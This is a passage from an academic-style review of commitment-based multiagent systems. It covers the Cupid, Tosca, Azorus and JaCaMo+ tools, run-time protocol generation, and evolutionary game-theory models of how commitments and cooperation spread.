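To work that out for a real sale, an agent needs more detail than CC(merchant, customer, paid, delivered), which leaves out the item and the price. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, show how adding them can go wrong. Their first example is a merchant who commits, for every price and every item, to deliver the item if the customer pays the price. Once a customer has paid, this merchant owes every item. If the payment names the item, the merchant owes only that item, but has still promised to deliver any item at any price the customer chooses. The commitment therefore has to take the item and the price from the merchant's own offer.

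Cupid is a language for writing commitments about events in a database. Each event has a time and an identifying number, and later events refer to the numbers of earlier ones, so an agent can match a payment to its order. In one example, a merchant offers goods at a discount:

| State of the commitment | What the database shows |
|---|---|
| Created | A quote |
| Detached | A quote, an order, and payment of at least 90% of the amount due within ten days of the quote |
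| Discharged | A shipment within five days of the payment |
| Expired | A quote, but no such payment in time |
| Violated | A quote and timely payment, but no shipment in time |

Cupid's compiler turns each commitment state into a database query, so a merchant can list all its violated commitments at once. The deadlines also deal with the merchant who keeps saying the receipt is on its way, because the commitment is violated when the time runs out. One commitment can depend on the state of another. For example, the merchant might promise a 110% refund if it violates the commitment to ship.

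Each agent runs these queries on its own database, so the answers can still differ. In *Tosca*, King, Günay and colleagues (2017) combined Cupid with information protocols and looked for a way to make the agents' answers agree. In their example, a customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive. The customer's database shows that the merchant must ship, but the merchant's does not, because the payment went to the escrow service. If a shipping firm delivers late, the customer can also see a violation that the merchant cannot.

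Tosca adds the missing messages to a protocol. If the creditor can tell that a commitment has been created, detached or violated, the debtor must be able to find out too, and the creditor must be able to find out about any discharge or expiry that the debtor can detect. Tosca breaks these requirements down into the individual messages they depend on. If an agent needs to know about a message that it neither sends nor receives, Tosca adds another message to pass on the information. In the escrow example, this lets the customer tell the merchant about the payment.

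King and colleagues proved that these additions do not introduce conflicting values or runs that get stuck. They also proved that agents can always reach alignment by sending further messages, though nothing forces them to. Their result assumes each message arrives in time for both agents to draw the same conclusion about a deadline. To make this realistic, they recommend deadlines about ten times longer than the greatest network delay or difference between clocks.

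Tosca needs an existing protocol to add to. *Clouseau* (Singh and Chopra, 2020) generates the protocol from a specification that a designer writes in terms of commitments. Singh and Chopra showed that the protocol allows every run that satisfies the specification and no others, keeps the agents' local views consistent, and always allows the agents to finish.

### Azorus

Commitments and information protocols now had their own tools, but programmers still had no convenient way to use both inside a BDI agent. Winikoff had pointed out in 2012 that agent programming lacked support for flexible interactions, and Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025) cite this in *Azorus* as the gap they set out to fill. Azorus combines Cupid's commitments and information protocols with Jason, one of the BDI languages on which Winikoff had based his own small language.

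Their example involves a buyer, a seller and a bank. The seller makes an offer, and the buyer may accept it and instruct the bank to pay. The bank transfers the money to the seller, who either ships the goods or sends a refund to the bank. Shipping and refunding supply the same piece of information, so the seller can do only one of them. The protocol has 658 complete runs, including one in which the seller ships before the buyer's acceptance has arrived. The designer lays four commitments over it, with deadlines in seconds for the sake of the demonstration:

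| Debtor and creditor | Created by | Detached by | Discharged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller to buyer | Offer | Transfer of at least the price within 5 seconds | Shipment within 5 seconds |
| Buyer to seller | Acceptance | Shipment within 5 seconds | Transfer of at least the price within 5 seconds |
| Seller to buyer | Offer | Violation of the commitment to ship | Refund of at least the amount paid within 2 seconds |
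| Bank to seller | Buyer's instruction | No condition | Transfer within 2 seconds |

The buyer's message creates the bank's commitment, which is awkward for Singh's view that a commitment arises from something its debtor communicated. Presumably the bank agreed to this when it took on the role.

From the protocol and the commitments, the Azorus tools generate four pieces of Jason code for each agent:

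- a protocol adapter, which works out what the agent may send, as in Kiko
- an event adapter, which records each message as a belief with its time
- a set of queries, which work out the state of each commitment from those beliefs
- a "materializer", which adds a belief whenever a commitment changes state, so that the change can trigger a plan

The programmer then writes only the agent's own plans. In the notation that Winikoff used, two of the seller's plans would be:

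*commitment to ship detached* : item in stock ← send shipment

*commitment to refund detached* : true ← send refund

With Azorus, the programmer doesn't have to insert updates to commitments by hand or write a plan for receiving each message, as Winikoff had done. The queries can also cover future violations, because the time of a violation is the deadline that the debtor misses. A seller can therefore check which commitments it will violate in the next ten seconds if it does nothing, and ship those goods now.

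Chopra and colleagues evaluated Azorus by argument rather than experiment, considering what goes wrong when a program has only the protocol or only the commitments. With only the protocol, a programmer might write "ship if the transfer has arrived", and the seller would ship even if the money came after the offer had expired. With only the commitments, the seller could send both the goods and a refund. These mistakes are plausible, but Chopra and colleagues wrote the faulty programs themselves and did not test whether other programmers make fewer errors with Azorus. In their survey of the tools, Chopra and colleagues class Azorus as an alpha version and Kiko as stable.

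Azorus does not prevent the standoff in which the seller waits for the money and the buyer waits for the goods. It also does not keep agents aligned by itself. In its own example, the bank's transfer goes only to the seller, so the buyer's records cannot show that the seller has to ship or has failed to. Forwarding messages, as Tosca does, would solve this. Chopra and colleagues suggest combining Azorus with such techniques or with a shared record.

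### One shared record or many separate ones

Jason programmers could already use a shared record. In *Commitment-based Agent Interaction in JaCaMo+*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018) extended JaCaMo, a platform whose agents can use shared software objects called artifacts. In JaCaMo+, an artifact holds the protocol's actions and a list of the current facts and commitments. When a customer's agent accepts a quote, it performs that action on the artifact, which updates the list. The platform then copies the change into the beliefs of every agent following the artifact. As in Azorus, a change in a commitment can trigger a plan.

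This makes it easy to vary an agent's behaviour. In the JaCaMo+ version of NetBill, the merchant's program normally waits for a request. A programmer can change one line to make it advertise a price or send the goods unasked. The other plans stay the same because they respond to detached commitments, whatever messages led to them.

A shared record also removes most problems with crossed messages. If Alice's payment reaches the artifact before Bookie's cancellation, the commitment is already detached, and cancelling it counts as a violation. If the cancellation arrives first, Alice has no offer left to take up. In both cases the artifact provides one authoritative answer, so agents don't need forwarding messages or rules about which message wins. The artifact can also identify violators without examining their programs, although Baldoni and colleagues let programmers decide what happens next.

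However, somebody has to run the artifact, and the others have to trust them not to alter the record. Every action passes through the artifact, so it shares the weaknesses that Jennings saw in a central controller. Christie and colleagues count reliance on central stores among the shortcomings of earlier commitment-based systems. An agent on a distant machine also learns of each change slightly late, so Alice might still send $12 for an offer that no longer stands.

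For a marketplace such as eBay, these objections are fairly weak. Its buyers and sellers already deal through eBay's computers, and eBay is the context that judges their disputes, so it may as well keep the record. The traveller, the hotel and the bank have no such host, so separate records suit them better. Their agreement depends on each agent sending the notices it owes, and an agent that profits from confusion may not send them. If the hotel falsely denies that the bank's payment arrived, alignment rules will not get the traveller a room. The traveller needs evidence, such as the certified logs that Venkatraman and Singh suggested, and a context willing to examine it.

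## What is fixed in advance, and protocols made at run time, 2012–2021

In nearly all the work so far, someone designs the protocol before the agents meet. Calling such systems "static" is ambiguous, because the word can refer to a fixed order of messages, a fixed protocol, or a fixed population whose members never change strategy.

Yolum and Singh built commitment machines to remove the fixed order, so NetBill's agents can complete a sale in several ways.

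A designer usually fixes the protocol in advance, choosing the roles, the actions and what each action commits an agent to. NetBill's customers could return goods only after Yolum and Singh had added an action for it. Winikoff wrote each action into his agents' programs, so a new action would need new code. Tosca and Clouseau generate messages automatically, but they start from a designer's specification. Günay, Winikoff and Yolum (2014), in *Dynamically generated commitment protocols in open systems*, mention two partial exceptions. Gerard and Singh had shown how a designer could revise an existing protocol systematically, and Artikis had let agents propose and decide on changes to some of a protocol's rules at run time.

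The groups in Singh's 1999 ontology can change members, who create, delegate and cancel commitments as they go. The models of protocols are narrower. NetBill has one customer and one merchant throughout, and Winikoff's test agents picked their actions at random, regardless of how earlier sales had gone. None of these models can represent how strategies spread. For example, if merchants who never deliver earn more than honest ones, other merchants may start to copy them.

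### Writing a protocol when it is needed

Günay and colleagues let the agents write the protocol themselves. They describe several ways a ready-made protocol can fail. A new agent may want to barter when the protocol calls for money. The delivery service may be down, so the customer has to collect the goods. Or a customer may run out of cash and need to pay later.

In their method, one agent generates candidate protocols, ranks them, and asks the other agents to agree to one. They treat a protocol as just a set of commitments and leave out the messages, which they think would be straightforward to add. This seems optimistic, given the trouble that crossed messages cause.

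In their example, a customer wants some furniture, and its agent has the following to work with:

- Goal: to have the furniture.
- Abilities: it can pay any of the other agents, and it can hand over materials or tools once it has them.
- Beliefs about services: a merchant can supply finished furniture. Builder 1 can make it if the customer provides materials. Builder 2, who is not a professional, needs tools as well. A shop can supply both materials and tools.
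- Beliefs about incentives: all these agents want payment.

The beliefs may be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

The method depends on a definition of what an agent can count on getting. Agent x "supports" a condition r if either of these holds:

- x has an ability that brings about r, and x supports everything that the ability requires.
- Another agent y, which x believes can bring about r, has made the commitment CC(y, x, d and w, r), and x supports both d and w. Here d is what y needs to do the job, and w is what y wants in return.

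An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the goal until it reaches things that the customer can do unaided:

1. The customer cannot make furniture, so it considers the merchant, who needs nothing except payment. The customer can pay. This gives a protocol with one commitment, CC(merchant, customer, merchant paid, furniture).
2. Builder 1 wants payment and needs materials. The customer can hand over materials only if it has some, so having materials becomes a new goal.
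3. The shop can supply materials in return for payment. This gives a protocol with two commitments, CC(shop, customer, materials paid, materials) and CC(builder 1, customer, materials provided and builder 1 paid, furniture).
4. Builder 2 needs materials too, so the algorithm reuses its answer from step 3. It then finds a way to get tools from the shop.

The full example has seven candidates because the customer also believes, perhaps wrongly, that the shop would supply either item if paid for either one. That gives two ways of using builder 1 and four of using builder 2.

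Günay and colleagues proved that every protocol this algorithm generates supports the customer's goal, and that the algorithm finds every such protocol that contains no unnecessary commitments. But the customer will get its furniture only if its beliefs are right and the others keep their commitments.

### Choosing between seven ways to get furniture

The customer ranks the candidates by utility, which is benefit minus cost. In the example, furniture is worth 15 to the customer, and tools are worth 8 because the customer can reuse them. Materials have no value of their own.

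The customer then allows for the risk that others will not deliver. It trusts the merchant to deliver with probability 0.9, builder 1 with 0.8, builder 2 with only 0.2, and the shop with 0.7 for materials and 0.6 for tools. If the customer uses builder 1, it gets furniture only if both the shop and the builder deliver, so the expected benefit is 0.7 × 0.8 × 15 = 8.4. The cost is 7 (2 for the materials, 1 for handing them over and 4 for the builder), which leaves an expected net benefit of 1.4.

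| How the customer gets furniture | Cost | Utility if everyone delivers | Utility after allowing for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it from the merchant | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Uses builder 1, paying the shop for materials | 7 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Uses builder 1, paying the shop for tools but getting materials | 8 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Uses builder 2, paying the shop for materials only | 13 | 10 | −6.94 |
| Uses builder 2, paying the shop for tools only | 14 | 9 | −7.94 |
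| Uses builder 2, paying the shop for both (two versions) | 16 | 7 | −9.94 |

Allowing for risk moves the merchant from last place to first. But the formula discounts only the benefits for risk and always subtracts the full cost. The customer doesn't have to pay the builder if the shop never supplies the materials. A customer who waits for the materials will spend 2 for certain and the other 5 only with probability 0.7, so its expected cost is 5.5. Builder 1 is then worth 8.4 − 5.5 = 2.9, almost twice as much as the merchant. Günay and colleagues point out that counting the full cost can be too pessimistic, but they do not adjust the ranking for it.

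To reach agreement, the customer starts with its favourite protocol and proposes each commitment to the agent that would be its debtor. If they all accept, the agents use that protocol. If one refuses, the customer tells any agents that accepted that the protocol won't be used, and tries its next choice. For example, it first asks the merchant to promise furniture on payment, and if the merchant refuses, it approaches the shop and builder 1. The other agents cannot make counter-offers.

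Refusals can correct some of the customer's mistaken beliefs. In the protocol with the highest utility before allowing for risk, the customer pays for materials and gets tools at no extra charge. The trust scores don't show whether the shop would agree to this deal, because they measure how reliably it delivers. The shop can calculate its own utility and refuse.

Every commitment in these protocols is a promise to the customer that binds the other agent only after the customer has paid. The customer therefore bears all the risk, as Günay and colleagues recognise. Their algorithm never generates a protocol in which the customer promises to pay on delivery.

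### How fast an agent can generate protocols

The experiments compared this algorithm, called GoalBased, with a simpler one, ProtocolBased, which works out every candidate from scratch. Günay and colleagues knew of no large collection of commitment protocols to test the algorithms on, so they generated artificial problems. They averaged each timing over 30 runs.

One experiment varied the number of services that could meet each goal from one to ten, with two preconditions per service and two incentives for the customer to choose between. GoalBased was always significantly faster than ProtocolBased (p < 0.05 with one service per goal, p < 0.005 with more), whose running time grew exponentially. Another experiment used three services per goal and varied the number of preconditions from one to three and the number of incentives from one to five. GoalBased was faster in every combination (p <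 0.005). On larger problems, ProtocolBased did not finish within a reasonable time, such as ten minutes.

These results measure only how fast protocols are generated. With ten services per goal, the artificial problems have 160,000 candidate protocols, because there are 20 ways to meet the main goal, each way requires three further conditions, and each condition can be met in 20 ways. An agent would still have to rank them all. The published algorithm also has no check for circular needs, so it would run forever if an agent needed tools to earn money and money to buy tools. Günay and colleagues considered ten services per goal unrealistically high, and named larger, more varied examples as perhaps the most important next step.

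A planner that knows every agent's goals could avoid the rounds of proposals and refusals. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) translates goals and commitments into a form that an existing planning program can use to check whether a system's agents can carry them out. The formalization handles amounts of money, so a payment of $6 followed by one of $4 counts as a payment of $10. It can also let a customer settle two orders with one cheque. This suits a designer checking a whole system, but the shop and the builders may not want to reveal their goals to a central planner. The furniture customer needs only its own beliefs, though these are sometimes wrong.

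### From private goals to public promises

The furniture customer gets what it wants by asking others for promises. An agent can also make promises itself, and *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) gives rules for when to do so. Some of the rules are compulsory, such as the one that detaches a commitment when its condition comes true. Others, called practical rules, are patterns of reasoning that an agent may follow or ignore.

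The practical rule "entice" is for an agent that wants something it cannot, or would rather not, bring about alone. Suppose the agent has an active goal s. Let ω be the combined conditions of the commitments it has already made in pursuit of s. The rule is then

if s is active and ω does not entail s, create Φ

where Φ is a set of new commitments whose conditions, together with ω, do entail s.

For example, a customer's agent wants a coffee and has not yet promised anyone anything. Nothing in ω entails "coffee", so the agent may create CC(customer, café, coffee, $9 paid). The café wants the $9, so a rule called "detach" lets it adopt the goal of supplying the coffee. This time the café takes the risk, because it supplies the coffee before it is paid. When the coffee arrives, the customer has achieved its goal and owes the café $9, and a rule called "deliver" lets the customer adopt the goal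 of paying.

Further rules keep goals and commitments consistent when plans change. If the customer suspends its goal to take a phone call, it also suspends the offer so that the café can serve someone else. If it gives up on coffee, it cancels the offer, unless the offer serves another goal.

Telang and colleagues call an agent's state coherent when its goals and commitments match in this way. An agent that unconditionally owes something, for example, should have an active goal of providing it. They proved that agents following the rules return to a coherent state, as long as they eventually apply the rules that fit their situation and don't suspend and revive the same goals forever. Agents can reach a coherent state without anyone getting a coffee, because an abandoned goal and a cancelled offer also match. The proof also assumes that messages arrive instantly, so it doesn't cover cases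 where Alice's payment and Bookie's cancellation cross in transit.

An overbooked airline would presumably be incoherent but still committed to every passenger. Designers may want their agents to be coherent, but an agent can have a commitment without being coherent.

### Promises to keep something true

The commitments described so far are promises to bring something about once, but many service contracts require a party to keep something true, as when a gardener commits to keeping a lawn green. Earlier researchers would have treated this as a promise that the lawn will always be green, so one brown week would break it for good, even if the gardener quickly revived the grass.

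In *Maintenance Commitments and Goals* (2014), Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith proposed treating such promises as a separate kind of commitment. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, write it as

S(x, y, l, m, d)

This means that if l holds, x is committed to y to maintain m until d becomes true. Maintaining m includes restoring it if it fails. The commitment therefore has an extra state, "sustain", for periods when m is false and x must restore it.

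Their main example is an aircraft engine. An airline commits to paying a manufacturer if the manufacturer commits to keeping the engine running until the contract expires. The manufacturer makes that commitment and adopts a matching goal, and the airline pays. Later the engine fails, which moves the commitment into the "sustain" state without violating it. The manufacturer adopts the goal of repairing the engine, and once it has done so, the commitment returns to its normal state.

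It is less clear when the manufacturer would have broken its promise, because the definition sets no time limit for repairs. Unless the manufacturer cancels, a violation occurs only when the engine is not running and the manufacturer itself forecasts that it will not run again. This fits badly with Singh's principle that whether a debtor has kept a commitment depends on the facts, not on anyone's opinion of them. In *Maintenance commitments*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023) assume that the agents' observations agree and that debtor and creditor agree on the state of each commitment. These assumptions rule out the disputes that airlines and manufacturers do have.

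### Promises that state the odds

Even a conscientious agent may be unsure that it can keep a promise. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021) studies probabilistic commitments (T, p), in which a provider promises a recipient to act so that some condition holds by time T with probability at least p. (This is Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan, not Munindar Singh.) For example, an airline that overbooks could promise each passenger a seat with probability 0.98, which would be closer to its plans than a guarantee.

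Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. A chef chops a tomato and puts it on a plate, and a waiter delivers it. The chef must also tend a pot that may start to boil, and the waiter has a customer in the dining room. The waiter would like a promise that the tomato will almost certainly be ready early, but that promise would leave the chef less free to deal with the pot.

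The two agents look for the commitment with the highest total value to both of them. There are infinitely many probabilities to choose from, but Zhang and colleagues proved that the agents need to check only a few for each deadline. Plotted against the probability p, each agent's value is a series of straight segments that get steeper as p increases, sloping down for the chef and up for the waiter. Between two neighbouring corners of the chef's graph, the chef's value is a straight line and the waiter's bends upwards, so their total is highest at one of the two corners. The agents therefore check only the corners of the chef's graph, which in the kitchen averaged 4.9 for each deadline.

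The chef does not know the waiter's exact situation, only a range of possibilities. It sends the waiter a short list of commitments and says how much each is worth to the chef. The waiter adds its own value for each and picks the commitment with the highest total. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 versions of the kitchen and scored the results on a scale from 0, for agents that made no commitment, to 100, for a central planner that could see everything. Agents scored 99.6 with a list of two commitments, 99.8 with a list of five, and 14.5 with random commitments.

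These scores are impressive for so little communication, but both agents are trying to maximise the same total, so the chef has no reason to misstate its values. Such a promise would also be hard to enforce in an open system. If the chef promises the tomato with probability 0.8 and the tomato is late, the chef may still have kept its commitment. The waiter could check this only by watching many attempts or examining the chef's program.

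### Whether it pays to keep a promise

None of these models calculates whether a debtor gains by keeping its commitments. In the furniture example, suppose the customer has paid the merchant 12, and supplying the furniture would cost the merchant 9. The merchant gains 3 if it delivers and 12 if it keeps the money without delivering, but it considers only the gain of 3 when deciding whether to accept the protocol. The customer's trust score might reflect this incentive to default, but Günay and colleagues take that score as given. The problem doesn't arise in the kitchen example, because the agents share their rewards.

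One of Telang and colleagues' practical rules lets a debtor cancel a commitment whose condition has already come true, on the grounds that it may be better off violating the commitment and accepting the penalty. But their model contains no penalties, so the agent would have to use information from outside the model to decide whether violation is better.

They deliberately left penalties to the context, in line with Munindar Singh's separation of what a commitment means from how agents use it. A seller who promises to ship a camera owes the same thing in a strict marketplace as in a lax one. If the penalty were part of the promise, what the seller owed would change whenever the marketplace changed its fines. And if a promise counted only when keeping it was profitable, a seller who profited by keeping the money and not shipping would have broken no promise, so the marketplace would have no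 violation to punish.

This is a good reason to keep incentives out of the definition of a commitment. But a customer who has to pay first also needs to know what the merchant would lose by not delivering, which the definition does not cover.

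## Commitments and cooperation in changing populations, 2012–2025

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread or die out in a population according to the payoffs they earn. For example, if merchants keep copying those who cheat, customers will stop paying in advance and honest trade may disappear. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the theory in 1973 to explain contests between animals. Since 2012, The Anh Han of Teesside University and various colleagues have used it to ask when agents that make and keep commitments would survive.

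They usually start from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two traders meet once, and each can send the other goods that cost the sender 1 and are worth 2 to the recipient. A trader cooperates by sending the goods and defects by keeping them. The payoffs have standard letters:

- If both cooperate, each gets R = 1.
- If both defect, each gets P = 0.
- If only one cooperates, that trader gets S = −1 and the defector gets T = 2.

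Defecting earns a trader 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other trader does, so two self-interested traders both defect and get nothing. Neither can retaliate, because they never meet again.

Now put 100 such agents in a population and pair them at random. From time to time, an agent A compares its average payoff, f_A, with the payoff f_B of another agent B, and copies B's strategy with probability

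1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect whether one agent copies another. If β is 1, an agent has a 0.73 probability of copying another that earns 1 more than it does. Agents also occasionally switch to a randomly chosen strategy. If the only strategies are "always cooperate" and "always defect", defectors earn more whatever the mix of the two, so they tend to take over.

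In *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and Santos (2012) added commitments to this picture. They described the main concern of earlier work on agents, including Chopra and Singh's alignment paper and Winikoff's BDI translation, as "how to formalize different aspects of commitment" and how to implement them. Their own aim was "an evolutionary explanation of commitment". In *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020) applied the approach to firms choosing technologies. They cited Singh and Winikoff together and said such studies use commitments for "regulating individual and collective behaviours". The new models add a population whose members change strategy, though none of these passages describes the earlier work as static.

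### Paying to arrange a deal

In the 2012 model, some agents propose a deal before they trade. A proposer pays ε to arrange it, and anyone who accepts and then defects pays the proposer δ in compensation. With ε = 0.05, δ = 4 and β = 1, the population consisted entirely of proposers 77% of the time and entirely of defectors 19% of the time. This calculation assumes that random strategy switches are so rare that one strategy nearly always takes over before the next appears. Proposers also dominated in simulations with more frequent switches, up to one in ten.

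That model left out an awkward kind of agent, which keeps its deals but never pays to arrange one. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, included it, making five strategies:

- A proposer offers a deal and cooperates if the other agent accepts. If the other refuses, they don't trade.
- A cooperator always cooperates and accepts any deal, but never proposes one.
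- A defector refuses all deals and always defects.
- A fake committer accepts a deal and then defects.
- A free-rider accepts a deal and cooperates, but defects when nobody has proposed one.

The table gives what the agent in each row earns from the agent in each column, with ε = 0.25 and δ = 4.

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | R − ε/2 = 0.875 | R − ε = 0.75 | 0 | S + δ − ε = 2.75 | R − ε = 0.75 |
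| Cooperator | R = 1 | R = 1 | S = −1 | S = −1 | S = −1 |
| Defector | 0 | T = 2 | P = 0 | P = 0 | P = 0 |
| Fake committer | T − δ = −2 | T = 2 | P = 0 | P = 0 | P = 0 |
| Free-rider | R = 1 | T = 2 | P = 0 | P = 0 | P = 0 |

When two proposers meet, only one of them has to pay for the deal, so each pays ε/2 on average.

### Fake committers and free-riders

To see which strategy tends to replace which, Han and colleagues used a test called risk dominance. Write π(A, B) for what A earns from B. In a large population, A is more likely to take over from B than the reverse if

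π(A, A) + π(A, B) > π(B, A) + π(B, B)

In other words, A earns more than B when the population is split evenly between them. For proposers against fake committers, the table gives

(R − ε/2) + (S + δ − ε) > (T − δ) + P

With the payoffs above, this simplifies to δ > 1 + 3ε/4. The compensation must exceed the cost of cooperating, which is the 1 the proposer loses by sending its goods, plus three quarters of the cost of the deal. For ε = 0.25, any δ above about 1.19 is enough.

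For proposers against free-riders, the condition is

(R − ε/2) + (R − ε) > R + P

which simplifies to ε < 2(R − P)/3, or about 0.67 here. The compensation δ has dropped out, because a free-rider never breaks a deal and so never has to pay. An observer checking compliance with commitments would find nothing wrong with it. But a population made up only of free-riders earns nothing, because each waits for somebody else to propose.

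Against plain defectors, proposers need only ε < 2(R − P), because the 2013 model deducts nothing from a proposer's payoff when the other agent refuses. Deducting for refused offers, as the 2012 model did, would tighten this condition to ε < 2(R − P)/3. Free-riders already impose that limit, so the 2013 model's more generous assumption does not affect the overall result.

Once δ is high enough to deter fake committers, raising it further makes almost no difference. The cost of arranging deals then determines whether cooperation survives. Even when that cost is low, proposers do not stay dominant. Cooperators gradually spread because they do slightly better than the proposers, who pay for the deals. Defectors, fake committers or free-riders can then exploit the cooperators, until proposers return and the cycle repeats.

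Proposers can do better by refusing to trade unless the other agent pays half the cost. Free-riders then have to contribute or go without a deal. The conditions relax to ε < 2(R − P) and δ > 1 + ε/4, so in the example a deal may cost up to 2 instead of 0.67. At 2, each agent's half equals its gain from trading.

Free-riders may also help cooperation evolve. The 2017 paper *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* modelled populations in which several strategies persist side by side. Proposers who did not know beforehand who would accept could isolate defectors only in alliance with agents that accept agreements but give up no payoff to secure them. Proposers who did know could establish themselves without this help. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) argue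 that recognising intentions can compensate when agreements are weakly enforced or use up much of the payoff. Jennings's robots also had to guess each other's plans, and an agent that does this well has less need to give up payoff for a promise.

### Compensation and punishment

An older explanation of cooperation is costly punishment, in which an agent gives up ε of its own payoff to reduce a defector's by δ, without any prior agreement. Han and colleagues found that when ε was about 0.05, δ had to be about 14 for punishers to produce as much cooperation as proposers did with far smaller compensation. One reason is that compensation goes to the wronged agent, while a punisher only loses payoff. Commitments also avoid "antisocial punishment", in which defectors punish cooperators, because only an agent that has accepted a deal can be liable under it.

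The comparison is slightly unfair to punishment, though. Proposers can walk away from anyone who refuses a deal, whereas punishers have to trade with everybody. This freedom presumably explains some of the proposers' success. When ε and δ are both large, punishment produces more cooperation, because punishers also penalise free-riders who defect without a deal.

The model assumes that someone penalizes fake committers. In the 2012 paper, the penalty δ could stand for a deposit, a legal penalty, a bad reputation or even emotional suffering, and how to set it up was outside the paper's scope. The 2013 paper considers enforcement that sometimes fails. If a proposer collects compensation with probability p, pδ replaces δ in the conditions. With δ = 4 and ε = 0.25, proposers still beat fake committers if they collect about 30% of the time. This is encouraging for a marketplace with imperfect records,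 provided that it can collect a penalty four times what an agent gains by cheating.

### Deals among larger groups

With more than two agents, a proposer also has to decide how many others must join. In a public goods game, each of N agents can contribute c to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of r, which is between 1 and N, and everyone gets an equal share. Suppose five agents can each contribute 1 and r is 3. If all contribute, each makes a profit of 2. An agent that keeps its money while the other four contribute makes 2.4.

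In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games* (2016), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts gave each proposer a minimum number of committed members, F, which includes the proposer. If fewer agents commit, the proposer calls off the venture. Treaties often have such thresholds. For example, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by at least 55 parties to enter into force, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11. In the model, the best threshold was higher when r was lower, which makes cooperation harder, and when deals cost more to arrange. Proposers did best by being strict about members who broke a deal that covered many rounds, but they could be lenient when the deal was short.

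Experiments with people are consistent with part of this. Han and colleagues cite one in which binding pledges produced high contributions and another in which a large enough refundable deposit did. But arranging a commitment cost nothing in either experiment, so neither tested the effect of the cost that matters most in the model.

The assumption that a proposer can stop the whole venture is a strong one. A country that stays out of a climate treaty, for example, still benefits if the others cut emissions. Han and colleagues had shown earlier that restricting the benefits available to those who refuse to commit, where possible, works better than abandoning the project, especially in large groups.

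Agents may also deal only with their neighbours. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played in overlapping groups of five. Fining those who broke a commitment produced the most cooperation when the fines were heavy and the commitment threshold was so high that nearly everyone had to commit. At that threshold, most surviving defectors had committed, so they could be fined. With light fines, intermediate thresholds allowed cooperation to survive in harsher games. Rewarding those who kept their commitments worked at any threshold.

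### Rewarding agents for joining

A fine for breaking a commitment does not affect an agent that never makes one. Han (2021) therefore considered an institution that also rewards agents for being willing to commit, in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*. Each agent makes three choices, which give eight possible strategies: whether to accept a commitment to cooperate, whether to cooperate if both agents accept, and whether to cooperate otherwise. Two agents that commit share a cost of ε.

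The institution has a budget of u per agent. It spends a fraction α on rewarding willingness to commit, and the rest on either rewarding those who keep their commitments or punishing those who break them. The table assumes a population whose members all accept and keep commitments, but defect when there is no commitment. It compares what a member earns with what a newcomer would earn by cheating or by refusing to commit, for u = 2, α = 0.25 and ε = 1.

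| Strategy | If the institution rewards compliance | If it punishes breach |
|---|---|---|
| Commits and cooperates | R − ε/2 + u = 2.5 | R − ε/2 + αu = 1 |
| Commits and defects | T − ε/2 + αu = 2 | T − ε/2 + αu − (1 − α)u = 0.5 |
| Refuses and defects | P = 0 | P = 0 |

Reward and punishment deter cheating equally well. In both columns, cheating leaves a player worse off than complying if (1 − α)u is greater than T − R, which is 1 here. But a reward for compliance also makes commitment more attractive than refusal, while a punishment for breach gives no one a reason to join. This helps explain Han's finding that, with a sufficient budget, reward promotes cooperation better than punishment.

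The payment for joining matters most when hardly anyone commits. Suppose everybody refuses and defects. A lone agent willing to commit finds no partner, so without the payment it earns the same as everyone else. With the payment it earns αu = 0.5 more, and others start to copy it. The institution can't spend everything on joining, because in this example an α of one half would leave too little to deter cheating. Han found that setting aside part of the budget for participation could significantly increase cooperation under both reward and punishment.

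Occasional mistakes about whether to join a commitment can also help sustain cooperation. If everyone always commits, an agent that would cooperate even without a commitment earns the same as one that wouldn't, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance and allow exploiters to spread. When somebody refuses to commit by mistake, the unconditional cooperator earns less, which keeps its strategy from spreading.

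The comparison favours reward in one respect. It makes rewards and punishments the same size, but when everyone complies, the institution has to pay every reward and hardly ever has to punish. Agents' fees are supposed to maintain the institution, yet the model does not require them to cover what it pays out.

### Games that agents may decline

Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, added the option to leave an interaction, much as a customer who has agreed to a deal can often still shop elsewhere. After deciding whether to commit, each agent can cooperate, defect or leave. If either leaves, both get a payoff σ, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. The added option brings the number of strategies to eighteen.

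The freedom to leave protects honest agents from cheats, and it made agents slightly more willing to commit. But once commitments cost anything, cooperation fell almost to zero and agents mostly left, preferring the guaranteed payoff σ to the risk of meeting a defector.

Song and Han then introduced a reward u, with two possible rules. The strict rule rewards only committed agents that cooperate, while the flexible rule rewards any committed agent that doesn't defect, including one that leaves. Under the strict rule, a reward above about 0.75 made cooperation widespread when σ was 0.1. The flexible rule also encouraged cooperation, but it let agents commit, leave at once and collect σ + u without risk. More agents did this as σ rose.

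The strict rule is better if the aim is cooperation, but it may not be better for the agents, because leaving is sometimes sensible. The flexible rule produced higher total payoffs when the alternative was valuable and the budget small. Similarly, everyone may be better off if Singh's merchant can cancel after its factory floods. But a marketplace that pays agents for signing up and then cancelling will attract agents that do only that.

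### Promises backed by reputation

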